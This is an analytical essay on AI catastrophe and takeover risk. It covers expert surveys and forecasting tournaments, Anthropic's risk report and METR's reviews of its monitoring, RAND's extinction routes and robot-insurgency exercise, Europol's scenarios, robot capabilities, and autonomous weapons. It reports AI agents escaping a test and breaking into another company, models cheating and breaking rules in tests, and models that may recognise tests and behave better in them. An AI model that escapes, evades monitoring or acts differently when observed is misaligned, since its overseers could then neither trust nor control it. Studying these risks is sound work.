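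Wording had an even larger effect on the survey's forecasts of progress. The researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date for even odds was 2116 when the question was about machines that could fully replace people in every occupation. The two events are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap is a reason not to give much weight to the difference between 5% and 10%.

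The researchers' answers also varied widely, which the medians do not show. The average answer to the general question was about 16%, far above the median, because a minority gave very high figures. Only about 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and they may have been more interested in the subject than those who did not. The median was also 5% in the 2016 and 2022 rounds, although the 2016 question about an "extremely bad" outcome was worded somewhat differently. AI improved enormously between 2016 and 2023, so either researchers learned nothing about the danger from that improvement or they use 5% as a convenient number for anything they consider unlikely but possible.

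Building AI and predicting its effects on the world are different skills. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to combine them in a 2022 tournament. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes the results. The 169 participants included experts on AI and other dangers, and 89 "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. They spent months writing down the reasons for their forecasts and trying to persuade each other.

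The tournament defined its events more precisely than the survey did. It defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. An AI takeover that killed fewer people than that would have counted as neither.

| Who gave the estimate | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Catastrophe caused by AI systems that seek power | 2070 | 5%, later above 10% |
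| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment caused by AI | None | 5% |
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | The same, caused by people's inability to control AI | None | 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 12% |
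| Superforecasters in the tournament | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 2.1% |

The AI experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and months of argument did little to close the gap. One explanation is that people who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to become experts on its dangers. Another is that superforecasters rely heavily on how often similar things have happened, which works well for elections and wars but less well for an event with no precedent. No one has a record of predicting human extinction, and the superforecasters earned their good records on questions that could be settled within a year or two.

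Some of the tournament's questions about AI progress have since been settled. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. Both groups had badly underestimated the speed of progress, the superforecasters more so. This is some reason to raise their estimates of the risk, but it doesn't show by how much, because forecasters who misjudged how quickly AI would learn mathematics could still be right about whether it will kill people.

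The institute then studied why people disagree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. After eight weeks of discussion, the two groups were still far apart. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, the groups were much closer, at roughly 40% and 30%. A good part of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI would become powerful. The sceptics expected slower progress, and events since then have counted against that view.

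All these exercises took place before AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into another company, and the participants might answer differently now. None of the exercises asked about robots. Still, even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is nearly four times the 0.1% at which studying the risk already looked well worth its cost, although most of the catastrophes they had in mind were presumably not uprisings.

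### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In 2025 a team at RAND asked how an AI system could physically cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, team member Michael Vermeer explained the study to general readers. The team tried to disprove its starting hypothesis, that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. It looked at nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate.

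Nuclear war was rated the least likely of the three to cause human extinction. People are too numerous and too spread out for the world's roughly 12,000 warheads to kill everyone, even counting fallout and the nuclear winter that might follow, though such a war could still kill billions.

Disease was harder to rule out. A germ that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 survivors, many of them in remote places, and human populations have recovered from smaller numbers. An AI system trying to cause extinction would have to find the survivors and kill them too. The team also considered heating the planet a plausible route, because some industrial gases trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. An AI system that could make enough of them without being caught might make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

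In each case, the AI system would need four things: the aim of causing human extinction, control of the physical systems involved (such as weapons or chemical plants), the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing for long enough, and the ability to survive without human maintenance.

The last of these requirements, which Ajeya Cotra also set for any lasting takeover, depends on robots. None of RAND's routes starts with an armed uprising, but machines would have to do the repairs and hunt down the last survivors. A shortage of capable robots therefore offers some protection against extinction, even if an AI system does its initial damage with a virus.

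RAND gave no probability because the future abilities of AI were too uncertain for a useful estimate and the method was not designed to produce one. The physical possibility of a route is little evidence that an AI system would ever have the aim and the means to take it. RAND instead listed developments to watch, such as AI systems gaining control of chemical plants or learning to operate without human help.

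*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal essay whose title uses the common shorthand for the probability of an AI disaster, criticized RAND as inconsistent. It asked why an AI system that could secretly take over enough factories to heat the planet couldn't also make more warheads. RAND has a partial answer, since warheads need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and closely guarded, while ordinary chemical works can make greenhouse gases. The essay's stronger and broader complaint is that extinction is a strange standard for safety, because a nuclear war that killed two billion people would not count as extinction.

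The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns on these dangers, objected from the opposite side. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, argued that killing everyone would be easy once an AI system was in charge. The system could order some people to kill others, or get a few people to make weapons under false pretences, with no time limit. If so, most of the difficulty lies in taking control. RAND's findings about warheads and germs would then matter less to the overall risk than whether an AI system could defeat a government, which the team had not set out to study.

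### Estimates in late 2026

On 9 November 2026, in the first of three Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Paul Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano co-invented the technique that trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The lectures are transcribed in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*.

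He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tries to stop them, including the American president, is as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. His definition does not require robots or many deaths, though he thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. His second lecture mentioned commandeered robots along with hacking, manipulation and new weapons, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

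Christiano said that he had no quantitative model behind "high risk" and no set of similar past events to compare it with, so any number was only somebody's opinion. He still estimated that a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people developed AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real chance was much lower, because he did not expect people to move that fast, but he still called it exceptionally high.

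Rob Wiblin, who introduced the lectures for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, first put the risk at perhaps 50% "if we don't take significant additional precautions". A little later he left out that condition and urged people to bring the risk "down from 50%", as though that were Christiano's estimate for the world as it is.

Christiano had given more exact estimates two months earlier, in September. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, and called these personal judgements. A constant risk of 4% a year would add up to only 11.5% over three years. Reaching 15% would take an average of nearly 6% a year in the second and third years, so his estimates imply that he expected the risk to grow.

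By November he seems to have become more worried. He told his audience that he now put the chance of a sustained acceleration of AI progress, with AI systems doing more and more of the research, at about two in three, up from even odds two months earlier. He pointed to the surge of AI results in mathematics in October and to a test made up of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI systems could now do about 40% of the jobs acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year before. These are good reasons to expect capable machines soon, but they don't show what goals the machines will have. For that he relied on the cheating and rule-breaking that had already turned up in tests, including the attack on Hugging Face in July.

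*p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects to this step. It points out that the alarming incidents have come from tests, often without the safeguards that companies put on commercial products, and it reports no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in the products themselves. That is reasonable reassurance about commercial chatbots, but it is less reassuring about a takeover, which might well start inside a company with a model that it had not yet released.

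Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has also given a personal estimate. He put the risk of human extinction within a decade at above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). That is more than three times what the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 for the rest of the century. Hubinger also judged current models to be low-risk, and nearly all of his estimate concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

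Anthropic makes a similar judgement about its current models in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, using words rather than percentages. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the 186-page document, notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to "low", from "very low" in the previous edition. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), another guide, says the assessment applies as of 15 July.

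Anthropic's argument in the report has four steps. The models probably cannot do much that Anthropic does not know about. The misbehaviour it has found is unlikely to do great harm. It is very unlikely that a model is severely misaligned in nearly everything it does without Anthropic having noticed. If something did go wrong, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage. Anthropic lists ways this argument could fail, including models that recognise tests and behave better in them, and abilities that appear suddenly as models grow.

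METR, one of the groups that investigated the July incident, has reviewed such claims several times. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was "very low but not negligible", partly because the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That kind of evidence is not available for a model that only the company's own staff have used.

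Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) were more critical in their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They also thought that the risk in July was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to its success in training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

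For METR's review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

METR had much fuller access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed on 5 November and covered AI systems that speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If AI is speeding up its own development, the limits on its abilities that kept the risk low in July may not last long.

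## Policy studies that rehearse an attack by robots

In autumn 2025 RAND published two studies of what an attack through robots might look like and what the US government would do about it. They left aside the probability of an attack. Knowing whether it was 1% or 5% would do little to help an official respond to one. One study describes the danger and proposes precautions. The other reports on an exercise in which officials and analysts spent two hours pretending that the attack had begun. Both assume that robots can do serious, large-scale harm, which was only partly true by late 2026.

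### Robots as insider threats

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of an insider threat to robots. The term usually refers to an employee who misuses the access that comes with the job. A household robot is already in the house, so someone who takes over its software does not have to break in. Vermeer and colleagues think future robots might be "one software update or hack away" from attacking the people around them, and that a flaw common to many models would let one attacker use them all.

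AGI would make this worse in two ways. It could help the attacker hack more machines, and it could let each machine work out for itself how to follow an order such as "block the road", so that nobody had to steer it. Vermeer and colleagues set out what different attackers might do:

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state | Stalking leaders, officials and their families | A continuing campaign of attacks | An insurgency by people, AI and robots together | General warfare by people, AI and robots together |
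| Organised group | Stalking or threatening rival groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several attacks with mass casualties |
| Individual | Stalking and extortion | Occasional assaults | One attack with mass casualties | None listed |

All the attackers in the table are human. Vermeer and colleagues mention a misaligned AGI as a possible attacker in the worst cases, but most of their paper is about hijacked civilian robots used as weapons, not an uprising. They exclude robots that an enemy state builds and sends to war.

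Their most detailed example is an attack on the neighbouring ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks in the area. Other driverless vehicles block the motorways to keep out the emergency services, and driverless locomotives block the railways. About a million people live or work close enough to be in danger from the blasts, fires and chemicals. The attack disrupts a third of the country's container shipping and damages a significant part of its oil refining. Repairs might be slow, because robots may have replaced the people who knew how to do them and nobody would trust the robots any more.

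The example leaves out where the explosives come from. Someone has to make each bomb and load it into a hijacked delivery van, and a group that could do that hundreds of times would also be dangerous with ordinary vans. The robots would mainly let a few people attack many places at once without being there. Blocking the roads looks much easier, since a driverless car only has to stop.

Vermeer and colleagues also warn that robots will vastly outnumber the officials responsible for protecting the public from them. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a government doesn't need one official for each robot, just as it doesn't need one for each car.

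### A pyramid of precautions

Vermeer and colleagues arrange their precautions in a three-layer pyramid. The bottom layer is safe design. A robot that malfunctions should move somewhere harmless, such as the corner of a room or the side of the road, and wait for someone to collect it. The middle layer is security against tampering and hacking. The top layer is law, including liability for manufacturers, compulsory standards and bans on the most dangerous machines.

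Some of the proposed rules are very specific. Robots could accept software updates only while plugged into an authorised charger. Drones would have to obey radio signals that kept them away from oil refineries. Robots that look after elderly people might be given a weak grip. AGI would not be allowed to run inside a robot's control system, or to write a new one without a person's approval. A robot vacuum cleaner would be fine in most homes and offices but not in the Oval Office, where the risk of spying far outweighs the saving in labour.

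Some of these rules are hard to reconcile. One rule would ban robots from receiving wireless signals except from authorised sources, to keep hackers out. Others would require wireless channels that let people take over a robot, warn it away or shut it down. Vermeer and colleagues would encrypt the channel for human control, which helps, but anyone who stole the means to shut down driverless cars could still stop all of them at rush hour. The paper includes traffic jams of that kind among the attacks it describes.

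The charger rule would prevent a hacker from reprogramming robots while they work, but if the hacker had corrupted the official update, each robot would still download it the next time it charged.

The surest precaution is to build robots that can do less. Vermeer and colleagues borrow a principle from cybersecurity called least functionality, under which a system has only the functions its job requires. A hacked vacuum cleaner can do much less damage than a hacked humanoid with hands. But customers want robots that can do more, and humanoids appeal commercially because one machine can do many jobs. Vermeer and colleagues accept that few, if any, useful restrictions come without an economic cost. They expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and reserve bans for combinations such as weapons and AGI in a civilian robot.

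They also doubt that bans would be easy to enforce. Inspectors could not check millions of robots, and a manufacturer could design a machine that met the wording of a ban but defeated its purpose.

For now, the conflict between safety and profit may be milder than they feared. Carolina Parada, Google DeepMind's head of robotics, has said that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy at particular tasks and the ability to do a broad range of them (UA.News, *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*). As long as that holds, a factory has reasons besides safety to buy a robot that does one thing well.

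Vermeer and colleagues want the government to set up institutions to manage these risks now, while designs are still cheap to change. This is a good argument, since a million robots with no physical off switch would be expensive to refit. But one of their precedents for acting before a disaster, the Transportation Security Administration, is awkward because Congress created it two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

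They also suggest that the United States should protect its own robot makers, because many of the leading manufacturers of humanoids are Chinese. A country with many robots from a rival state would be at greater risk from a malicious software update. But a third party could hijack an American robot with the same flaw just as easily, so buying American would reduce the first risk but do little about the others.

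### The Robot Insurgency exercise

The following month, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) reported in *Infinite Potential* on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. RAND held the runs over two months beginning in spring 2025, with different participants each time. Each took two hours and required no preparation. The participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a RAND facilitator played the national security adviser.

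In the first half, the committee meets after a huge cyberattack on American driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The participants must advise the president on how to respond and prevent another attack.

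The second half takes place a week later. The government has confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through machines worldwide and begun to act for themselves, for example by taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown. The scenario comes close to a robot uprising, although many of the machines are pumps and power controls that few people would call robots.

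What participants wanted to do depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and mobilise to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Assemble a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading |

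These responses are incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. In every run, participants suggested that the government invest in identifying more quickly who is behind such an attack.

An attacker would therefore have a strong reason to plant false clues. If an AI agent left traces that pointed to Chinese hackers, two governments might spend the first week threatening each other while the agent spread. The exercise didn't include this possibility, but the participants' choices imply it.

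Finding the answer may also take longer than a week. OpenAI needed nearly two months in 2026 to make sense of its own agents' messages, even though it had their records. Investigators would presumably work harder after 26 deaths, but they might have to start without knowing whose AI they were looking for.

Participants looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible for the attack. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

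### The missing off switch

In all four runs, participants wanted to shut down infected machines and disconnect vulnerable infrastructure, but they rated the government's ability to do so as poor. The government would need to know which machines were in the country, which were at risk and who could switch them off. The companies that make and run the machines would have to help at short notice, and many of those companies are foreign. Some participants wanted physical off switches built into the machines, since a compromised robot might not respond to a command to stop. Two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights.

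A selective shutdown matters because a general one could do more harm than the attack. Switching off every networked pump, vehicle and power control in the United States could easily kill more than 26 people. Participants knew their emergency measures would have large side effects, but they could not say how large and asked for more analysis.

Once the groups learned that AI agents were responsible, they all wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Suggestions ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which would disable electronics over an area, including those that people there depended on. Participants also wanted to know what the agents were after and how to talk to them.

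One group realised that it might have no reliable way to talk to anybody, because the agents had probably compromised the telephone network. All four groups thought cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI, and said a private channel between the two governments would help if it were set up before any crisis.

Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree. Some participants thought citizens might have to help by destroying dangerous machines, but others pointed out that citizens might destroy the machines needed for recovery.

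According to Smith and colleagues, participants were generally pessimistic, and many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively because AI agents were so widespread. Most of what the participants asked for would have to exist beforehand, including backup systems for finance, food and health care.

### How much a two-hour exercise can reveal

The Robot Insurgency exercise can reveal weaknesses in preparations for an emergency in which AI agents have escaped and spread around the world. Because the exercise assumes that this has happened, the participants' difficulties are not evidence that it will.

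The exercise also cannot be used to learn which responses would work, because RAND wrote both halves in advance. The agents spread through the world's machines whatever the participants decided in the first hour, so a group that ordered an immediate shutdown would have faced the same crisis a week later as a group that did nothing. No participant played the AI agents, which might otherwise have made mistakes, run out of computing power or fallen out with each other, as the real agents did in July 2026.

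The organisers also influenced the discussion by suggesting courses of action. Their outline of the scenario already included military options and a shutdown of digital systems, so it isn't surprising that participants discussed both. The questions that participants could not answer are better evidence. If senior participants do not know which machines the government can turn off, that is a useful finding, and it would be just as worrying in a war with China.

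Even this evidence depends on who took part. The breakdown Smith and colleagues give adds up to 50 people, of whom 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

| Run | Current or former officials | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

Only the fourth group looked much like a real meeting of officials. The third was nearly all junior analysts. Smith and colleagues often say how many groups raised a point but not which ones, so readers cannot check whether the officials saw the problem differently.

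RAND started by inviting officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added agencies with national security duties, people who had shown an interest in AI, and people whom other invitees or its own experts recommended. It chose the analysts for their knowledge of AI. This is a reasonable way to find well-informed participants, but it is also likely to select people who already take the danger seriously. A real committee would include some people who thought the idea was silly and would argue for blaming China.

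RAND says it invited people from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. It does not mention anyone from a company that makes robots or runs a power grid, or from the Department of Homeland Security, whose list of critical infrastructure the participants relied on when they didn't know what to protect. Some of the former officials may have had experience of this kind, but people from those organisations might have known more about which machines could be switched off. The participants' low opinion of the government's abilities is therefore a reason to investigate those abilities, but it does not measure them.

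Smith and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with better tools for the players, such as a quick way to identify the attacker. That test would be more informative because it could show which tools changed people's decisions.

### Who paid for the studies

Both studies came out of RAND's work on the geopolitics of AGI, which RAND funds from its operating income and donations. The donors include Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked when he wrote his report, and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Cambridge centre. RAND says its donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations".

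Nothing in either study suggests that it was written to alarm people. A paper with that aim would probably not have said that the benefits of robots will usually outweigh the risks. Vermeer and colleagues also had a reviewer from outside RAND, at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, while Smith and colleagues thank only reviewers from RAND.

Donors can influence which questions people study even if they don't influence the answers. Tallinn's money makes studies of AI disasters more likely, whatever they conclude. He helped found the Cambridge programme and helps fund the one at RAND, so the two institutions' interest should not be counted as two independent signs that the risk is serious.

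### Europol's rioters

Europol, the European Union's police agency, has imagined a different conflict, in which people attack robots. Its Innovation Lab published a 48-page report, *The Unmanned Future(s)*, on 8 December 2025. *Europol imagines robot crime waves in 2035* (Hart, 2025) describes a scenario in which robots are everywhere and people who resent losing their jobs to them turn to "bot-bashing" and riots, demanding that society "put people first". According to To Vima, a Greek newspaper, Europol expects the trouble in poor urban areas with high unemployment.

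Smashing a delivery robot is a crime in Europol's scenario, but some of RAND's participants would have encouraged it as civil defence. The police would need to know fairly quickly whether robots were attacking.

Europol also imagines robots that do harm, usually because a criminal has hijacked them. Robots that care for elderly or disabled people might spy on families, manipulate patients or groom children. Terrorists or gangs might use swarms of drones. Police who seized a misbehaving robot would struggle to tell whether it had acted "intentionally" or by accident. Once inside the police station, the robot might keep recording or escape. Officers would carry "RoboFreezer guns", a term that GB News' *EU police warn of looming 'Robocop-style dystopia' within decade* quotes from the report.

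The best-supported parts of Europol's report concern machines that criminals already use, mostly drones under human command. *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems* (Riehle, 2026) says that Europol treats 2022 as the year in which organised crime began using unmanned systems in the air, on the ground and under water. Europol also finds that the police have limited ability to stop criminals who use them in large numbers.

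The rest is speculation, as Europol more or less admits. A spokesperson said the agency "can't predict the future" and was trying to anticipate plausible scenarios. Martim Brandão, a robotics lecturer at King's College London, told Hart that hacked home robots were a plausible worry, since similar incidents had already happened, but that he knew of no evidence for violent reactions to automation. The idea of such reactions is not absurd, since English textile workers smashed machines in the 1810s. Europol's date of 2035 is harder to defend, because robots would first have to become cheap and common enough to provoke riots.

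Brandão's main complaint was that Europol overlooked the threat from police. He worried more about police and intelligence agencies exploiting weaknesses in robots than about terrorists doing so. His point applies even more to RAND's participants, who wanted the government to be able to shut down privately owned machines across the country. A government that could use this power to stop a robot insurgency could also use it to stop the cars of people driving to a protest.

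### What robots could do by late 2026

The worst cases that Vermeer and colleagues describe involve robots that can move around freely, use their hands skilfully and carry a computer powerful enough to run an AGI. By December 2026, robots moved around well but used their hands with uneven skill, and the most capable AI models still had to run on computers outside the robot.

On 25 November Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, published a test in which nine general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine got full marks for steering it through a warehouse without moving the packages in its way. A separate program kept the robot balanced for them. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had found that leading models could not control a humanoid without a controller trained in advance.

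The models did much worse when they had to pick things up. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts at ten household and industrial tasks. It could play a toy piano, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and together the models loaded five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. In every successful attempt at putting a box on a shelf, the robot squeezed the box between its palms. Seven of the nine models broke a dish even though they had information that it was fragile.

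Robots do better with software made for them and a job they have been trained to do. On 10 November Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a trial of it on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each car needed. It succeeded 96% of the time.

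A 4% failure rate would matter little to an attacker, though it is a nuisance on a production line and DeepMind says the last 4% will be difficult to eliminate. If someone hijacked 1,000 lorries to block a city's roads and 4% of them failed, 960 would still work. High reliability matters more for work with many steps, because each step is another chance to fail. At 96% per step, a robot would complete ten steps without a mistake only about two times in three.

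Destruction is also easier than maintenance. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives results for the previous version of the software, from July, on an Apollo robot with five-fingered hands. The robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. It tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts and used a dustpan in 32%. Robots with those hands would be better at taking a power station apart than at keeping it running, so they might help with an attack long before they could sustain a takeover.

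The third condition, a powerful AI inside the robot, is the furthest from being met. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which delays the robot's responses, according to UA.News. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reported that an earlier version of Astra was far too large to run on a robot and had to pause for seconds at a time to plan its next movement. Running the AI in a data centre gives the owners of the servers a fairly good off switch, because the robot loses most of its intelligence when the connection fails. But a hacker who got into the data centre could command every robot connected to it.

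Robots have become harder to trick into dangerous actions, but perhaps not hard enough. DeepMind published a test of whether disguised requests can get robots to act dangerously. Infobae reports that the language model overseeing the robot resisted 99.5% of the time, up from 82% for an older model. UA.News gives 98.8%, up from 73.5%, and the two outlets may be using different measures. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once if the model resisted 99.5% of the time, and about a 70% chance if it resisted 98.8% of the time. A trick that worked on one robot would probably work on others with the same software.

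The number of robots that could take part in an attack is uncertain. Vermeer and colleagues estimate from market data on mobile robots, driverless vehicles and drones that millions of robots are in use, but sales figures include machines that have since broken. The kind of robot matters more than the total. Epoch AI, a research group, says that the large majority of industrial robots in use follow a fixed script or a human operator. A welding arm bolted to a factory floor could injure somebody standing next to it, but it could not join an attack on Los Angeles. Capable humanoids are still rare enough that one factory trial made international news, so an attack in 2026 would have to rely mostly on vehicles and drones.

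All these results are rough guides. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* points out that Astra briefly led another robot test because enough of its 42 tasks rewarded general knowledge. With a few more tasks that required precise movement, a different model might have led. Real buildings are also harder for robots than simulated ones. One company's robot could walk on almost every surface but tripped on a thick carpet.

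However, robots can improve quickly without new bodies. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which an AI model, Astra, tried to stand three bottles upright using robotic arms. It succeeded in five of ten attempts, taking a median of nearly 17 minutes. With modified control software, it succeeded in all ten and took four minutes. *Robot-Use Agents*, a post on an MIT website, says AI agents may soon be able to operate any robot connected to the internet. If so, a software update could make a robot bought in 2026 much more useful and much more dangerous.

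## How an uprising differs from autonomous weapons

A robot attack in 2026 would have to rely mostly on vehicles and drones, and armies already own many armed ones. Some can choose a target and fire without human approval. People often discuss these autonomous weapons together with a robot uprising, since in both cases a machine kills without a person firing the weapon. But an autonomous weapon normally kills because its owners sent it to, while an uprising requires machines with aims that nobody gave them.

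### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The current version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that meets this definition counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and could stop it.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as one formation of tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model. A drone that dives on whatever its software recognises as an enemy radar is therefore autonomous. If an operator picked one radar on a map and sent the same drone to destroy it, the drone would be semi-autonomous, even if it flew there by itself.

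Some missiles start looking for a target only after launch. The directive treats them as semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that maximize the chance that the missile will find only the intended target when its sensor switches on. If a crew fired one into a busy shipping lane, the missile would select which ship to hit. The same weapon can therefore count as semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how people use it.

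The definition does not mention AI. Phalanx, a decades-old rapid-firing gun that shoots down incoming missiles, meets it in automatic mode. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011) explains that armies accept automatic operation because incoming fire arrives too quickly for a person to react.

Directive 3000.09 excludes mines, unarmed machines and cyber weapons. Like an autonomous weapon, a mine attacks without further orders, but mines have had their own international rules for decades.

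The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a similar definition, according to *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. A person activates the weapon, which then selects a specific target and attacks it. The Red Cross emphasises that whoever launched the weapon may know what kind of target it is looking for, but not whom it will hit or when. A soldier who was a lawful target at launch may have surrendered by the time the weapon finds him. The Red Cross does not regard a drone as autonomous if AI only helps it navigate and a person still chooses the target and gives the order to fire.

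Neither definition requires machines to cooperate with each other or to disobey. A single drone with one warhead can be an autonomous weapon, and its owners would consider disobedience a defect.

### Five differences

| | Autonomous weapon | Robot uprising |
|---|---|---|
| Who intends the harm | The people who order its use | No person |
| What has failed | Possibly nothing | People's control over what the machines pursue |
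| Which law or body deals with it | The laws of war, national weapons reviews and UN talks in Geneva | None specifically |
| What evidence exists | Weapons in service and reports from wars | AI agents that broke rules during tests, without robots |
| What would prevent it | Limits on targets, area and time; human approval of attacks; a treaty | AI systems with safe aims, and a reliable way to stop them |

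A commander can intend an attack without intending each death. The British note of 2011 placed legal responsibility on the last person to authorise the activity, but acknowledged that this assumes the machine will keep behaving predictably after the order. In an uprising, no commander would have authorised the attack. People such as developers who had ignored warnings would still be to blame, but for carelessness rather than for ordering the killing.

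The Pentagon's directive counts human error, software mistakes, jamming, enemy hacking and surprises on the battlefield as failures. It also says that reducing failures does not mean "never engaging targets". Many opponents of autonomous weapons object even when a weapon works and kills the right soldier, because they think a machine should not make that decision. An uprising is different because nobody could describe it as the system working properly.

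The law is much more developed for autonomous weapons than for an uprising. Under the directive, three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces use them. Supervised defences against incoming missiles are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has also used armed drones. No comparable body of rules covers an uprising, and the American law on catastrophic risk gives officials no power over AI developers.

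A treaty could end the use of autonomous weapons if governments obeyed it. No government is planning a robot uprising, so there would be little point in a treaty that banned one. Governments could agree to limit the AI systems that might start an uprising, but that treaty would have to cover computers and training methods, most of them civilian.

### Three announcements in one week

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, their case for banning fully autonomous weapons, on 19 November 2012. The first version of the US Department of Defense's directive, *DoDD 3000.09*, is dated 21 November. The University of Cambridge announced its proposed centre on 25 November, and the BBC had published its story about a robot uprising by the next day.

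The timing was probably a coincidence. According to Scharre (2023), a Pentagon working group drafted the directive, and the group could hardly have written and cleared a new policy in two days to answer a human rights report. The founders of the Cambridge centre had been discussing their idea since 2011.

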